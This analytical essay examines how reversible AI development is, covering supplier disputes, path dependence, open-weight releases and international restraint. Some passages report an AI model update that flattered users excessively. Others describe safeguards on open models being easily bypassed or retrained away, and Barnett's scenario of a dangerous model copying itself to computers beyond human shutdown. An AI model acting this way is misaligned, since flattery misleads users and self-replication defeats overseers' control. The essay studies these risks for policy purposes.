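Anthropic also sued. In March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, suspended the measures, but she acknowledged that the Pentagon could still try to phase out Claude by other lawful means (Good Morning America, 2026). In August she ruled that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully in labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, hearing a separate challenge, ruled two to one for the Pentagon (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting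 of Anthropic*, 2026).

The department kept moving its work in the meantime. At the end of August it added OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok to its AI portal, where staff could already use Google's Gemini (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). On 11 September officials expected to have all classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

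The 180 days ran out on 2 September, so the department was about a month late. Some of the delay may be due to the lawsuits. Lin observed that officials had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after they labelled it a risk, which she took as a sign that they did not really fear sabotage. They may also have found Claude hard to give up. Still, one of the world's largest organisations was on course to replace a frontier model in its most sensitive systems in about seven months, which is quick for military equipment. A customer without the department's willing substitutes and cooperative supplier would probably need longer.

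Easy replacement doesn't always make AI safer. The department wanted to remove Anthropic's restrictions, and it could press its demand because other developers were ready to take the work. OpenAI said that its agreement for classified use had more guardrails than Anthropic's, so the department may not have ended up with looser terms. But a developer that sets strict limits on its models is in a weak position if its customers can leave within months.

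The second event involved consumers. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's standard model, from the menu. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the old model and others because they had become attached to its manner. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could keep GPT-4o, and within a week it was back on the menu for all paying subscribers. Altman wrote that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier kinds of technology, and that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake.

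This apparent entrenchment didn't last. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure somewhat understates users' attachment, because people on the free plan could no longer choose GPT-4o. Even so, it may have represented several hundred thousand people. Users had delayed the change by six months but did not prevent it.

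A company can also change a model without withdrawing it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and reversed it within days. Developers can do this only with models they run on their own or rented computers, because they can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Governments can also regulate the development of frontier models. Sexton notes that the EU, California and New York already do, although the US federal government does not.

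### Applications and the ban on nudification apps

Thousands of companies build applications on top of models, and most users can switch applications in minutes. A firm that has connected an application to its records and routines needs longer. Rules for models may miss applications. Sexton gives the example of agentic systems such as OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw, which use models to control a computer and pose risks of their own.

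The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn photographs of people into fake nude images, came late. Such software has been publicly available since at least 2019, when the news site Motherboard reported on an app called DeepNude. Its maker withdrew it within days, but copies continued to circulate. The European Commission announced that the ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026, more than seven years after Motherboard's report.

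The ban on nudification apps became law through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that came into force on 27 July 2026, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU had argued that companies needed more time because the technical standards weren't ready. But the high-risk duties also apply to software that many employers, banks and public bodies use, whereas few respectable businesses would lose anything from a ban on nudification apps. Legislators could act quickly against these apps, even though they weren't new, because hardly anyone could defend them.

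The drawback of this ease is that the ban covers only one harm. General image-making tools remain legal, and legislators would have to repeat the process for the next abusive use. It is also too early to know whether the ban works, since people outside the EU can still run such apps and copies are easy to make. The United States has addressed the same harm with the Take It Down Act, which, as Sexton describes it, makes it a federal crime to distribute intimate images without consent but does not restrict the tools that made them.

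### The institutions that use AI

This layer consists of the ministries, hospitals, schools and firms that use AI, and no company supplies it the way Nvidia supplies chips. To go back, an institution that has reorganised its work around AI would have to undo those changes and recover the skills its staff had lost, and neither has a standard price.

The Department of War changed its supplier but did not cut back on AI. It gave its staff more chatbots, and in September officials described early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. The dispute is therefore good evidence that a large institution can replace a model. Nobody asked the department to stop using AI, so the dispute provides almost no evidence about whether it could manage without it.

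AI developers may be the institutions most dependent on AI. Sexton wrote in May 2026 that AI had written nearly all the code in Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Such a company could presumably return to human programmers, but only by hiring many more of them or working much more slowly.

The people who run institutions can steer them, and governments have particular influence as customers. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. One department's purchasing decision thus affected many private firms without a new law. Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse and AI companies' influence over politics as reversible. These ratings are judgements, but they fit the evidence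 here, which contains several cases of institutions changing suppliers and none of an institution giving up AI.

### Whether one fixed layer limits the others

Being able to change the upper layers separately does not by itself make them open. If the chips and data centres are fixed, someone choosing a model may be choosing among products that the same few companies make possible. The Department of War replaced Claude with models from Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, but these are also American companies that depend on enormous data centres, and the department had no other kind of supplier to turn to.

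DeepSeek's failed training run is direct evidence that lower layers constrain higher ones. The company had the researchers and money to make a new model, but the chips it was under pressure to use delayed the release. Contracts can have a similar effect, since a developer that has given a cloud company rights over its technology can't freely decide how to sell it.

Like the power of the big cloud companies, these constraints mostly affect who can compete, and have much less effect on how a model behaves or what people may do with it. OpenAI didn't need new chips to reverse the update that made its model flatter users or to retire GPT-4o, and the EU didn't need its own data centres to ban an application. So the objection shows that a wide choice of models doesn't make the industry open to newcomers, but not that regulators must change the chips before they can do anything else.

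Dependence on AI in the upper layers also makes chips harder to use for control. Barnett describes a last resort for states that don't trust each other's monitoring, in which they switch off their AI chips and let foreign inspectors confirm it. They would lose the economic benefits of running existing models, a modest loss if few institutions relied on AI but a very large one if hospitals, banks and armies did. Chips could remain as concentrated and as easy to find as they are today, while using them for control did more damage each year as dependence on AI grew.

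| Layer | Main suppliers | What replacing a supplier takes | Who can steer it | How entrenched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, through a few factories such as TSMC's | Nearly two years for DeepSeek's partial switch; China's own chips likely to trail until at least 2030 | The US government and the few others that host key suppliers | Very hard to replace, fairly easy to regulate |
| Data centres and cloud | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | About two years per building and billions of dollars per site; less to rent elsewhere | Owners, and planning, energy and tax authorities | Hard to replace, possible to regulate |
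| Models | About seven frontier developers | About seven months for the Department of War, with help from the old supplier | Developers, often within days; legislators more slowly | Weakly, apart from some users' attachment |
| Applications | Thousands of companies | Minutes for most consumers, longer for firms that have integrated them | Their makers, and legislators one use at a time | Weakly, where few legitimate users would lose |
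| Institutions | None; the institutions themselves | Unknown for giving up AI, since none has tried | Managers, ministers and government buyers | Uncertain, probably increasing |

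## Whether deep learning and scaling are a locked-in technical path

The Department of War could replace Claude in about seven months partly because the substitutes work in much the same way. Frontier developers all use deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, and training adjusts the connections between them. Most frontier language models share a design called the transformer, and for years developers improved them mainly by scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. A customer who changes supplier therefore keeps the same method. If that method is hard to leave, part of the early window may have closed even where customers can switch models easily.

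### The typewriter and the theory of path dependence

Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to narrow later ones, even when a better option exists. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of path dependence. Christopher Sholes spent years rearranging the keys of his machine to stop the type bars from jamming. After Remington took over manufacture in 1873, it moved the R to the top row so that salesmen could type the brand name, "Type Writer", from one row. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 such machines in the United States, and rivals sold other layouts, including one whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Manufacturers were settling on QWERTY by the mid-1890s, even though engineers had by then found ways around the jamming.

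David attributed this to the arrival of touch typing in the late 1880s, which teachers adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. Because typists' skills had to match their machines, each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and each new machine gave typists another reason to learn QWERTY. Retraining typists was expensive, while fitting a different keyboard to a machine was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David argued that competition had standardised the industry too early, and on the wrong system.

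### How chance can fix the worse option

Brian Arthur modeled technological lock-in mathematically in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The model's main assumption is that a technology improves as more people adopt it, because makers learn from its use.

Suppose that two designs, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the buyers, type R, value A at 5.5 points and B at 4. The other half, type S, value A at 3 and B at 5.5. Each earlier sale of a design adds one point to its value for the next buyer. If everyone bought B, buyers would on average be half a point better off than if everyone bought A, so B is the better design for the group. Here are the same five buyers in two different orders:

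| Buyer | R buyers arrive first | Value of A / B | S buyers arrive first | Value of A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R buys A | 5.5 / 4 | S buys B | 3 / 5.5 |
| 2 | R buys A | 6.5 / 4 | S buys B | 3 / 6.5 |
| 3 | R buys A | 7.5 / 4 | R buys B | 5.5 / 6 |
| 4 | S buys A | 6 / 5.5 | R buys B | 5.5 / 7 |
| 5 | S buys A | 7 / 5.5 | R buys B | 5.5 / 8 |

Once A leads by three sales, S buyers choose it too, so every later buyer does. Once B leads by two, R buyers choose B too, and B wins in the same way. Until then, each arrival is equally likely to move the lead by one in either direction, so the average final lead must be zero. If p is the chance that A wins, then 3p = 2(1 − p), so p is 40%. A, the worse design, therefore wins two times in five, although every buyer knows the values and chooses sensibly.

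The example also shows how the cost of control rises. When R buyers arrive first, a government could keep B in the race by paying the fourth buyer, an S type, slightly more than half a point. After twenty sales of A, the same buyer would want more than 17.5 points, and each further sale adds another point. Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favourite should tilt the contest towards it at the outset, because timing becomes "all-important". He also saw that this advice runs into the information problem, since the eventual value of a neglected technology is hard to know and exploring many unknown paths is expensive.

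One of Arthur's real cases was the car. Petrol engines seem to have gained their decisive lead over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. Arthur cited engineering studies suggesting that a properly developed steam car might have been preferable, though he advised caution about such claims. If he was right about the dates, petrol had already led for about ten years when the House of Lords debated dust in 1908.

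### The objection that harmful cases are rare

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to its main rival, the keyboard that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David had relied on a US Navy experiment from the 1940s, which supposedly showed that retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days. According to Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), the Navy compared the first test with the last for typists on Dvorak's keyboard, but compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four for those on QWERTY. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the measured gain on QWERTY by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and a later researcher reported that he had run this one himself.

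Other famous cases of lock-in also look weak. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) points out that the Beta video format lost to VHS despite a two-year head start, because buyers wanted tapes long enough for a film. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts a 2009 laboratory experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none.

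Liebowitz and Margolis also objected on theoretical grounds that if B really is better, its owner can profit by cutting the price for early buyers until B takes the lead. Arthur had ruled this out by assuming that nobody owned or priced the technologies. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that harmful lock-in requires a better alternative that people know about and could adopt but don't, and that such cases are rare at most.

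They did accept that people often make a sensible choice on the information available and later regret it, when changing would be costly. They did not count this as a market failure, because nobody could have known better. But the Collingridge dilemma describes exactly this situation, and the car and its smog are an example. Their objection therefore does not refute the dilemma, but it does make it much harder to assume that a technology is inferior merely because it won early.

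### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is the best-known application of these ideas to AI. Hooker uses "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

Her main example is the neural network itself. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but few others saw deep neural networks as promising until about three decades after the first ones appeared. Ordinary processors handle complicated instructions one after another, while neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. In the 2000s, researchers began to train networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games and animation that happened to be good at this. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to teach a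 network to recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same problem with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Software mattered too. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers used LISP and Prolog. These programming languages suited symbolic AI, in which people write down knowledge and rules for a computer to follow, but they were awkward for writing neural networks. CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, has a similar effect now, as DeepSeek's engineers found when they tried to switch away from Nvidia's chips.

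Hooker feared that specialised chips would repeat the pattern in favour of neural networks. She cited capsule networks, designed to correct weaknesses in image recognition such as trouble with rotated objects. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, which engineers had tuned for the multiplications that standard networks use. By the estimate she used, designing a new chip cost $30–80 million and took two to three years, and it paid off only if people used the chip for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore prefer to design for methods that already have customers.

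Hooker's history is good evidence that hardware can hold back a strong idea for decades, though she admits that it is hard to know how a failed idea would have done on different chips. Her history also shows that a field can escape such a constraint, because neural networks eventually displaced symbolic AI, which had better software, the funding and most of the researchers. Researchers can also influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises them to write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to make them.

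### Whether AI research has narrowed

If AI is locking into one method, research should be crowding into fewer topics. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) tested this on an online archive of 1.84 million papers that ran to August 2020. The study picked out the AI papers, used an algorithm to sort their words into 750 topics, and discarded 193 of these as too generic or too hard to interpret. It then measured diversity by how evenly papers were spread over topics, by how different the topics were from one another, and by a combination of the two.

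Diversity rose strongly after 2012 but stopped rising from 2017, by the measures that account for how papers were spread. It still stagnated, and in some versions declined, after changes to the definition of an AI paper, the sorting algorithm and the number of papers per year. Research expanded greatly in this period, with 60% of all the AI papers appearing after 2018, but it did not become more varied.

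Klinger and colleagues also found that papers with company authors were less diverse than the rest on every measure. The companies concentrated on language, vision and computing infrastructure, and did less work on health applications, the social effects of AI and methods other than deep learning. In a comparison of 188 individual organisations, however, only five of the eighteen estimates of the company effect were clearly different from zero. Some of the narrowest institutions were leading universities, including Stanford and MIT. Companies may therefore be only part of the cause.

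The data end more than two years before ChatGPT. For the years since, *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts topics in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword, less than 4% of the total. In 2025, 3,720 of 19,800 papers had one, or about 19%. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows the same move towards language models across 77 computer science conferences.

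Research attention has shifted heavily toward language models, but many papers still cover other topics. Excluding the language-model papers leaves about 16,000 in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2022, though some of these surely used language models without listing them as a keyword. These counts also don't measure diversity, and measures of diversity can mislead. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that research in health and the life sciences appeared to narrow sharply after 2022, but filtering out 105 stock phrases removed much of the effect. Physics and mathematics showed no narrowing.

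These studies suggest that AI research stopped becoming more varied in the late 2010s and that a growing share of it now concerns one kind of model. They can't show that the field has abandoned a better approach.

### What has changed and what has not

"The current path" can mean neural networks in general, the transformer design or the practice of scaling, and their recent histories differ.

Scaling has already changed. Its main form was pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Models' errors fell predictably as developers added data and computing power. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), by early 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reportedly been disappointed by their latest big pretraining runs, though some observers disputed that the approach was failing. One suspected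 cause was a shortage of good text. An estimate put the world's stock at about 300 trillion tokens (pieces of words), and leading models seemed to use about 15 trillion, so the trouble had apparently started long before the stock ran out.

Developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. Developers can improve these models' answers by using more computing power on each question. Pretraining continued, because a reasoning model still needs a capable pretrained model to start from, but it was no longer the main way to make progress. Khanbayov and Kurban's method for spotting topics about to surge identified reasoning as one to watch from 2026. The method was right about one time in four in their tests.

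Developers switched to reasoning models quickly, partly because these are also neural networks and run on the same chips in the same data centres. They were like the typewriter makers in David's account, who could cheaply fit another keyboard, rather than the typists, who would have had to learn again. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing random noise step by step, spread for a similar reason, as they too are neural networks that run well on GPUs. Khanbayov and Kurban counted about 128 papers on them in 2022 and 2,101 in 2025.

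It is harder to judge whether the transformer is locked in. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that chipmakers will tune their hardware to transformers and so hold back rivals such as text diffusion, which generates text with a method used for images. This would be another case of the hardware lottery, but probably a much milder one than capsule networks faced, because text diffusion also relies mostly on the multiplications that GPUs do well. The further a new design departs from those operations, the more it would cost to develop.

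No other method has replaced neural networks at the frontier. That may be because chips, software and skills have locked the field in, or because nothing else works as well. Under either explanation, rival methods would perform poorly today, since they have received little of the money and effort spent on neural networks. Hooker's 2020 doubts about how far neural networks could go are less convincing now, because the same basic method has since produced agents that finish substantial programming tasks.

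### What a settled method means for control

AI is easier to regulate when the method for building it is settled. Caputo describes how scaling by pretraining helped regulators. A big training run needed huge numbers of chips and a great deal of energy, which governments could track. Few companies could afford one, and its size roughly predicted what the model could do. Several laws therefore use training compute as a threshold. When developers can improve a model by having it reason for longer, training compute is a weaker guide to its abilities, and Caputo expected more companies to reach the frontier. He recommended that governments require more transparency and monitor data, algorithmic advances and the computing power that models use when they answer.

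Regulators had relied on one part of the technical path staying the same, and that part proved the easiest to change. Rules about testing a finished model's behaviour are less exposed to such changes, because they apply however its developer built it.

On the other hand, a settled method may be hard to make understandable or safe. A person can in principle read the rules of a symbolic AI system, but a neural network learns its own internal representations, which nobody writes down. Klinger and colleagues list other weaknesses of deep learning, including unreliable behaviour in situations unlike the training data, which makes these systems unsafe in new situations or with malicious users. If these faults are inherent to deep learning, committing to it rules out some remedies.

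How much lock-in matters depends on whether a method that is easier to understand could do the same work as deep learning. No symbolic system comes close to handling the range of tasks that frontier models can, and one that did might need so many rules that nobody could check them either. Lock-in also helps researchers who try to understand neural networks, since a new method in every generation would force them to start again.

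The usual reply to worries about lock-in is that companies would spend what it takes to find a better method. Liebowitz and Margolis similarly argue that the owner of a better technology has a reason to invest in getting it adopted, and AI companies have far more money to invest. Hooker's estimate of $30–80 million for a new chip is tiny compared with what the four largest spenders now invest each year. The rapid move to reasoning models also supports the reply. A method that improves performance and uses existing chips will probably spread within a year or two.

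The reply is less convincing for methods that need different hardware. Hooker notes that chips made from new materials take 10 to 20 years to develop, and economic studies reviewed by Klinger and colleagues suggest that firms in a race favour quick returns over larger, later ones. The reply is weakest for a method whose main advantage is that people could understand or correct it. The owner of B can afford to subsidise early buyers only if later buyers will pay for what makes B better. If customers pay mainly for performance, a safer method that performs equally well offers little profit, unless regulators or large buyers reward safety.

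Governments could also fund research into neglected methods, and Klinger and colleagues see a case for doing so, but the scale of the industry makes this difficult. In 2018 the US defence research agency DARPA announced a $1.5 billion programme to support new chip technology. The big four's spending for 2026 is nearly five hundred times that. Arthur warned that small subsidies to an option that has fallen behind do nothing, while large ones may drive out the leader. Governments may also choose the wrong method. In the 1980s Japan's fifth-generation computer project built machines for logic programming, which suited symbolic AI but was of little use for neural networks.

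## Open-weight release and other steps that cannot be undone

The obstacles described so far make AI expensive to change, but a government or company willing to pay could overcome most of them. Nobody can take back a model once its weights are published. Collingridge advised keeping mistakes correctable, and by that standard the open release of a dangerous model is about the worst decision available.

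### What a developer gives away

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The release need not include the training data or code. On 27 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them at a time, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which would fit on a portable hard drive. About a dozen of Nvidia's H200 chips have enough memory to hold it. Few households own such chips, but a small company can rent them. Weaker models need much less memory. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier's performance within a year.

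Moonshot had a commercial reason to release K3's weights. Three days after unveiling the model, the company stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let other companies run K3 on their own computers. Willison found that seven providers were already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, on the day of the release. The licence requires larger companies that sell K3 as a service to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot has grounds to sue a company that breaks the terms, but it can't delete copies of the weights, and criminals are unlikely to comply with the licence.

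The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and answers users' requests on computers it controls. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, this control lets the developer detect misuse, repair safeguards as people find holes in them, ban users and withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses all these options. People can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run the model where nobody can monitor it.

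AISI also describes benefits of open models. Users can run them privately, without sending data to the maker, and adapt them to their own tasks, and safety researchers can examine them from the inside. A released model can't be recalled if it proves dangerous, but for the same reason users can depend on a harmless one, since nobody else can alter or retire their copy. Many of the people who protested about GPT-4o wanted that kind of permanence.

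### Whether safeguards can survive release

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has a model's weights can continue its training, and AISI says this kind of safeguard is often easy to reverse. When AISI measured the hacking abilities of recent open models in 2026, DeepSeek's V4-Pro only occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past the refusals with little effort.

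CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and called its safeguards mixed. They let the model help develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models CAISI used for comparison. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick into misbehaving than other Chinese open models, but that finding applies only to the model as Z.ai released it. Someone could retrain it to remove the safeguards instead of tricking it.

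Retraining can easily restore a model's willingness to help with harmful tasks, so a safeguard that survived it would have to limit what the model is able to do. One way is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. This suits specialised knowledge, such as how to make a particular pathogen more harmful, although a user could still supply the missing documents. It is poorly suited to hacking, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the aim is to exploit it or repair it. AISI thinks that combining several methods, covering training, safeguards, auditing and access, could meaningfully reduce the risk, but that none guarantees safety. For now, a developer has to judge whether a model is too dangerous to publish without having seen how the public uses it, when the information problem is at its worst.

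### How far open models trail the frontier

If a developer doesn't publish a model, the model's abilities stay out of general circulation only until someone else publishes an equally capable one. The lag between closed and open models therefore roughly measures how long withholding works.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent measurement, from 3 December 2026. It uses an index of several tests to find when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open model's score. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before the measurement. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the lag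 grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

Other measurements mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed by four months on average between January and May 2026, and in October it put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. AISI's estimate for hacking was four to seven months. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to a closed model released about six months earlier, and in hacking ability to one released about four months earlier. The post *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and reports that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

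| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability, best open model | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

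It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025, so by its tests the lag has shortened. By Epoch AI's overall measure it has grown slightly, from an average of about three months in October 2025. AISI warns that its figures can't be used to predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. All these comparisons use released models. Developers may have had stronger ones in private, so the lag behind the best existing models could be longer.

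### Barnett's fifteen pathways

Withholding therefore works for months, and governments that wanted a longer delay would have to stop anyone from training such models. Barnett examines whether they could, imagining that the major governments one day decide further frontier development is too dangerous. They would ban training runs above a set number of operations, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, restrict research that would undermine the ban and let one another check compliance. People could keep using existing models. Barnett names fifteen developments that could make this plan much harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

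| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones | Cheating on chip monitoring |
| Limits on training | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods and longer reasoning | Training spread over many small sites; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Creating one; releasing one; releasing one that can run itself | | |
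| Politics | | Social dependence and public support; geopolitical change | Company influence; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

Barnett rates five items as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible. The arguments that AI is already entrenched rest on money, dependence and lobbying, none of which he rates as almost impossible to reverse. In his view, the spread of models and knowledge does more to close the window than investment does.

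Algorithmic progress is in the first column because nobody can make researchers forget a better method. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing power, and estimates collected by Barnett put the reduction at a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, training an equally capable one in the same time would take ten chips after a little over six years at the slow rate, or about 20 months at the fast one.

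A government could respond by lowering the limit on training, but each reduction would catch more harmless uses and smaller groups of chips. Barnett thinks the approach would probably fail altogether if progress went far enough, for example if one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. The example above assumes that past rates continue, but they may not, since any such model may need a minimum amount of computation. Depending on which of the two estimated rates is right, a rule based on chips might last for several years or become useless before a legislature had finished with it.

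Barnett's second reason for doubting limits on training is that a new method might need far less training. Reasoning models already make training compute a weaker guide to ability, but they are a mild case of this problem because they may still need large groups of chips to do anything dangerous, and governments could monitor those chips.

Barnett also argues that merely creating a dangerous model is close to irreversible, even if its developer never releases it. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, could do much to help build one that would, or could do either after someone modified it. The developer could delete such a model but could not prove to a rival government that it had deleted every copy, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A large model takes up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training spreads copies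 of the weights across many chips and saves intermediate versions. Even with tamper-proof records, someone might recover the weights by measuring the hardware as it ran, and the developer itself would be best placed to do so.

Governments that could not confirm the deletion would have to watch for signs that somebody was using the model. This is much harder than watching for training, because a finished model can run on so few chips. The last of the five, a dangerous model that can find its own computers and copy itself to them, would be harder still. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet as ways to stop such a system, and he thinks even these might not work.

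The ratings are Barnett's judgements, and he gives no method for them. In the table, for example, he rates the spread of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but in the text he writes that it "might be effectively irreversible" once it is wide enough. He also has a strong view of what governments should want. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, concludes in its *Summary* (2026) that humanity needs an "off switch" for AI development and will probably have to use it. He also co-wrote Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes a treaty to stop dangerous advances while people keep using today's AI. Readers who expect that a halt will never be needed will worry less about losing the ability to impose one.

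Barnett's paper also weakens any simple contrast between technology and money. He marks which pathways can cause or worsen others, and some of the reversible ones lead to irreversible ones. For instance, states' refusal of inspection may lead to the creation of a dangerous model, and company influence worsens both that refusal and social dependence. A future government could undo a company's influence over policy within a few years and still face the risks of a dangerous model built in the meantime. So money may matter mainly through the irreversible steps it helps bring about.

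The window Barnett describes also applies to one particular change, an internationally verified halt or slowdown. He says his measures matter less for governments that would accept much lower assurance, such as those relying on legal liability or on companies reporting their safety results. Even if a halt were no longer possible, a government could still require tests before release.

### What marginal risk leaves out

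Many defenders of open release would deny that publishing a model is a decisive step. They ask about its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. If a criminal can already get the same help from a search engine, a closed model or last month's open model, one more open model adds very little risk.

The lags support this up to a point. Claude Fable 5.1 had been on sale for 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights came out, so the release did not introduce a new level of ability, but it did let people use that ability with no company able to watch or stop them. Open models can also be cheaper. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far in the simulation, but an attacker could run it about seventy times for the price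 of one attempt with the closed models, which may make up for its weaker performance.

The argument works less well for a series of releases. Each developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly better than the best open model already available. Each release then raises the baseline for the next, and the baseline never goes back down. After a hundred such releases, the best open model can go from being unable to plan a serious attack to being able to, even though no single developer added much risk.

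Marginal risk is a good test of whether one developer should publish one model. The window for controlling a dangerous ability, however, stays open only while someone could still keep that ability out of general circulation. The first open model to have it closes the window, and later ones make almost no difference. Regulators who concentrate on the most famous developer may therefore miss the decisive release if it comes from a less famous one.

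### Open models and the power of a few firms

Another reply is that open models reduce a different kind of entrenchment, customers' dependence on a few companies. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. A customer who dislikes a closed developer's prices or terms can move to a model that no developer can withdraw. On the other side of the debate, Krywko quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who warned that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism". His employer would lose sales in such a world, though that doesn't make him wrong.

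Open release makes it easier to replace a model developer such as OpenAI, but it does much less to reduce dependence on companies such as Amazon and Nvidia. Models of K3's size still need data centres full of specialised chips, and the AI Now Institute argued that the big cloud companies are paid regardless of who built the model. Having more suppliers did not immediately lower prices either, as most of the seven companies that offered K3 on its first day charged the same as Moonshot.

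Barnett's remedies would have the opposite effect. He wants governments to keep the chip supply chain concentrated, limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, and encourage them to rent computing power from large, trackable data centres instead. This would make AI easier to restrain, and it would also strengthen the cloud companies. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* raises a related worry that many versions of international restraint would concentrate power, but still concludes that people should try hard to be able to restrain AI.

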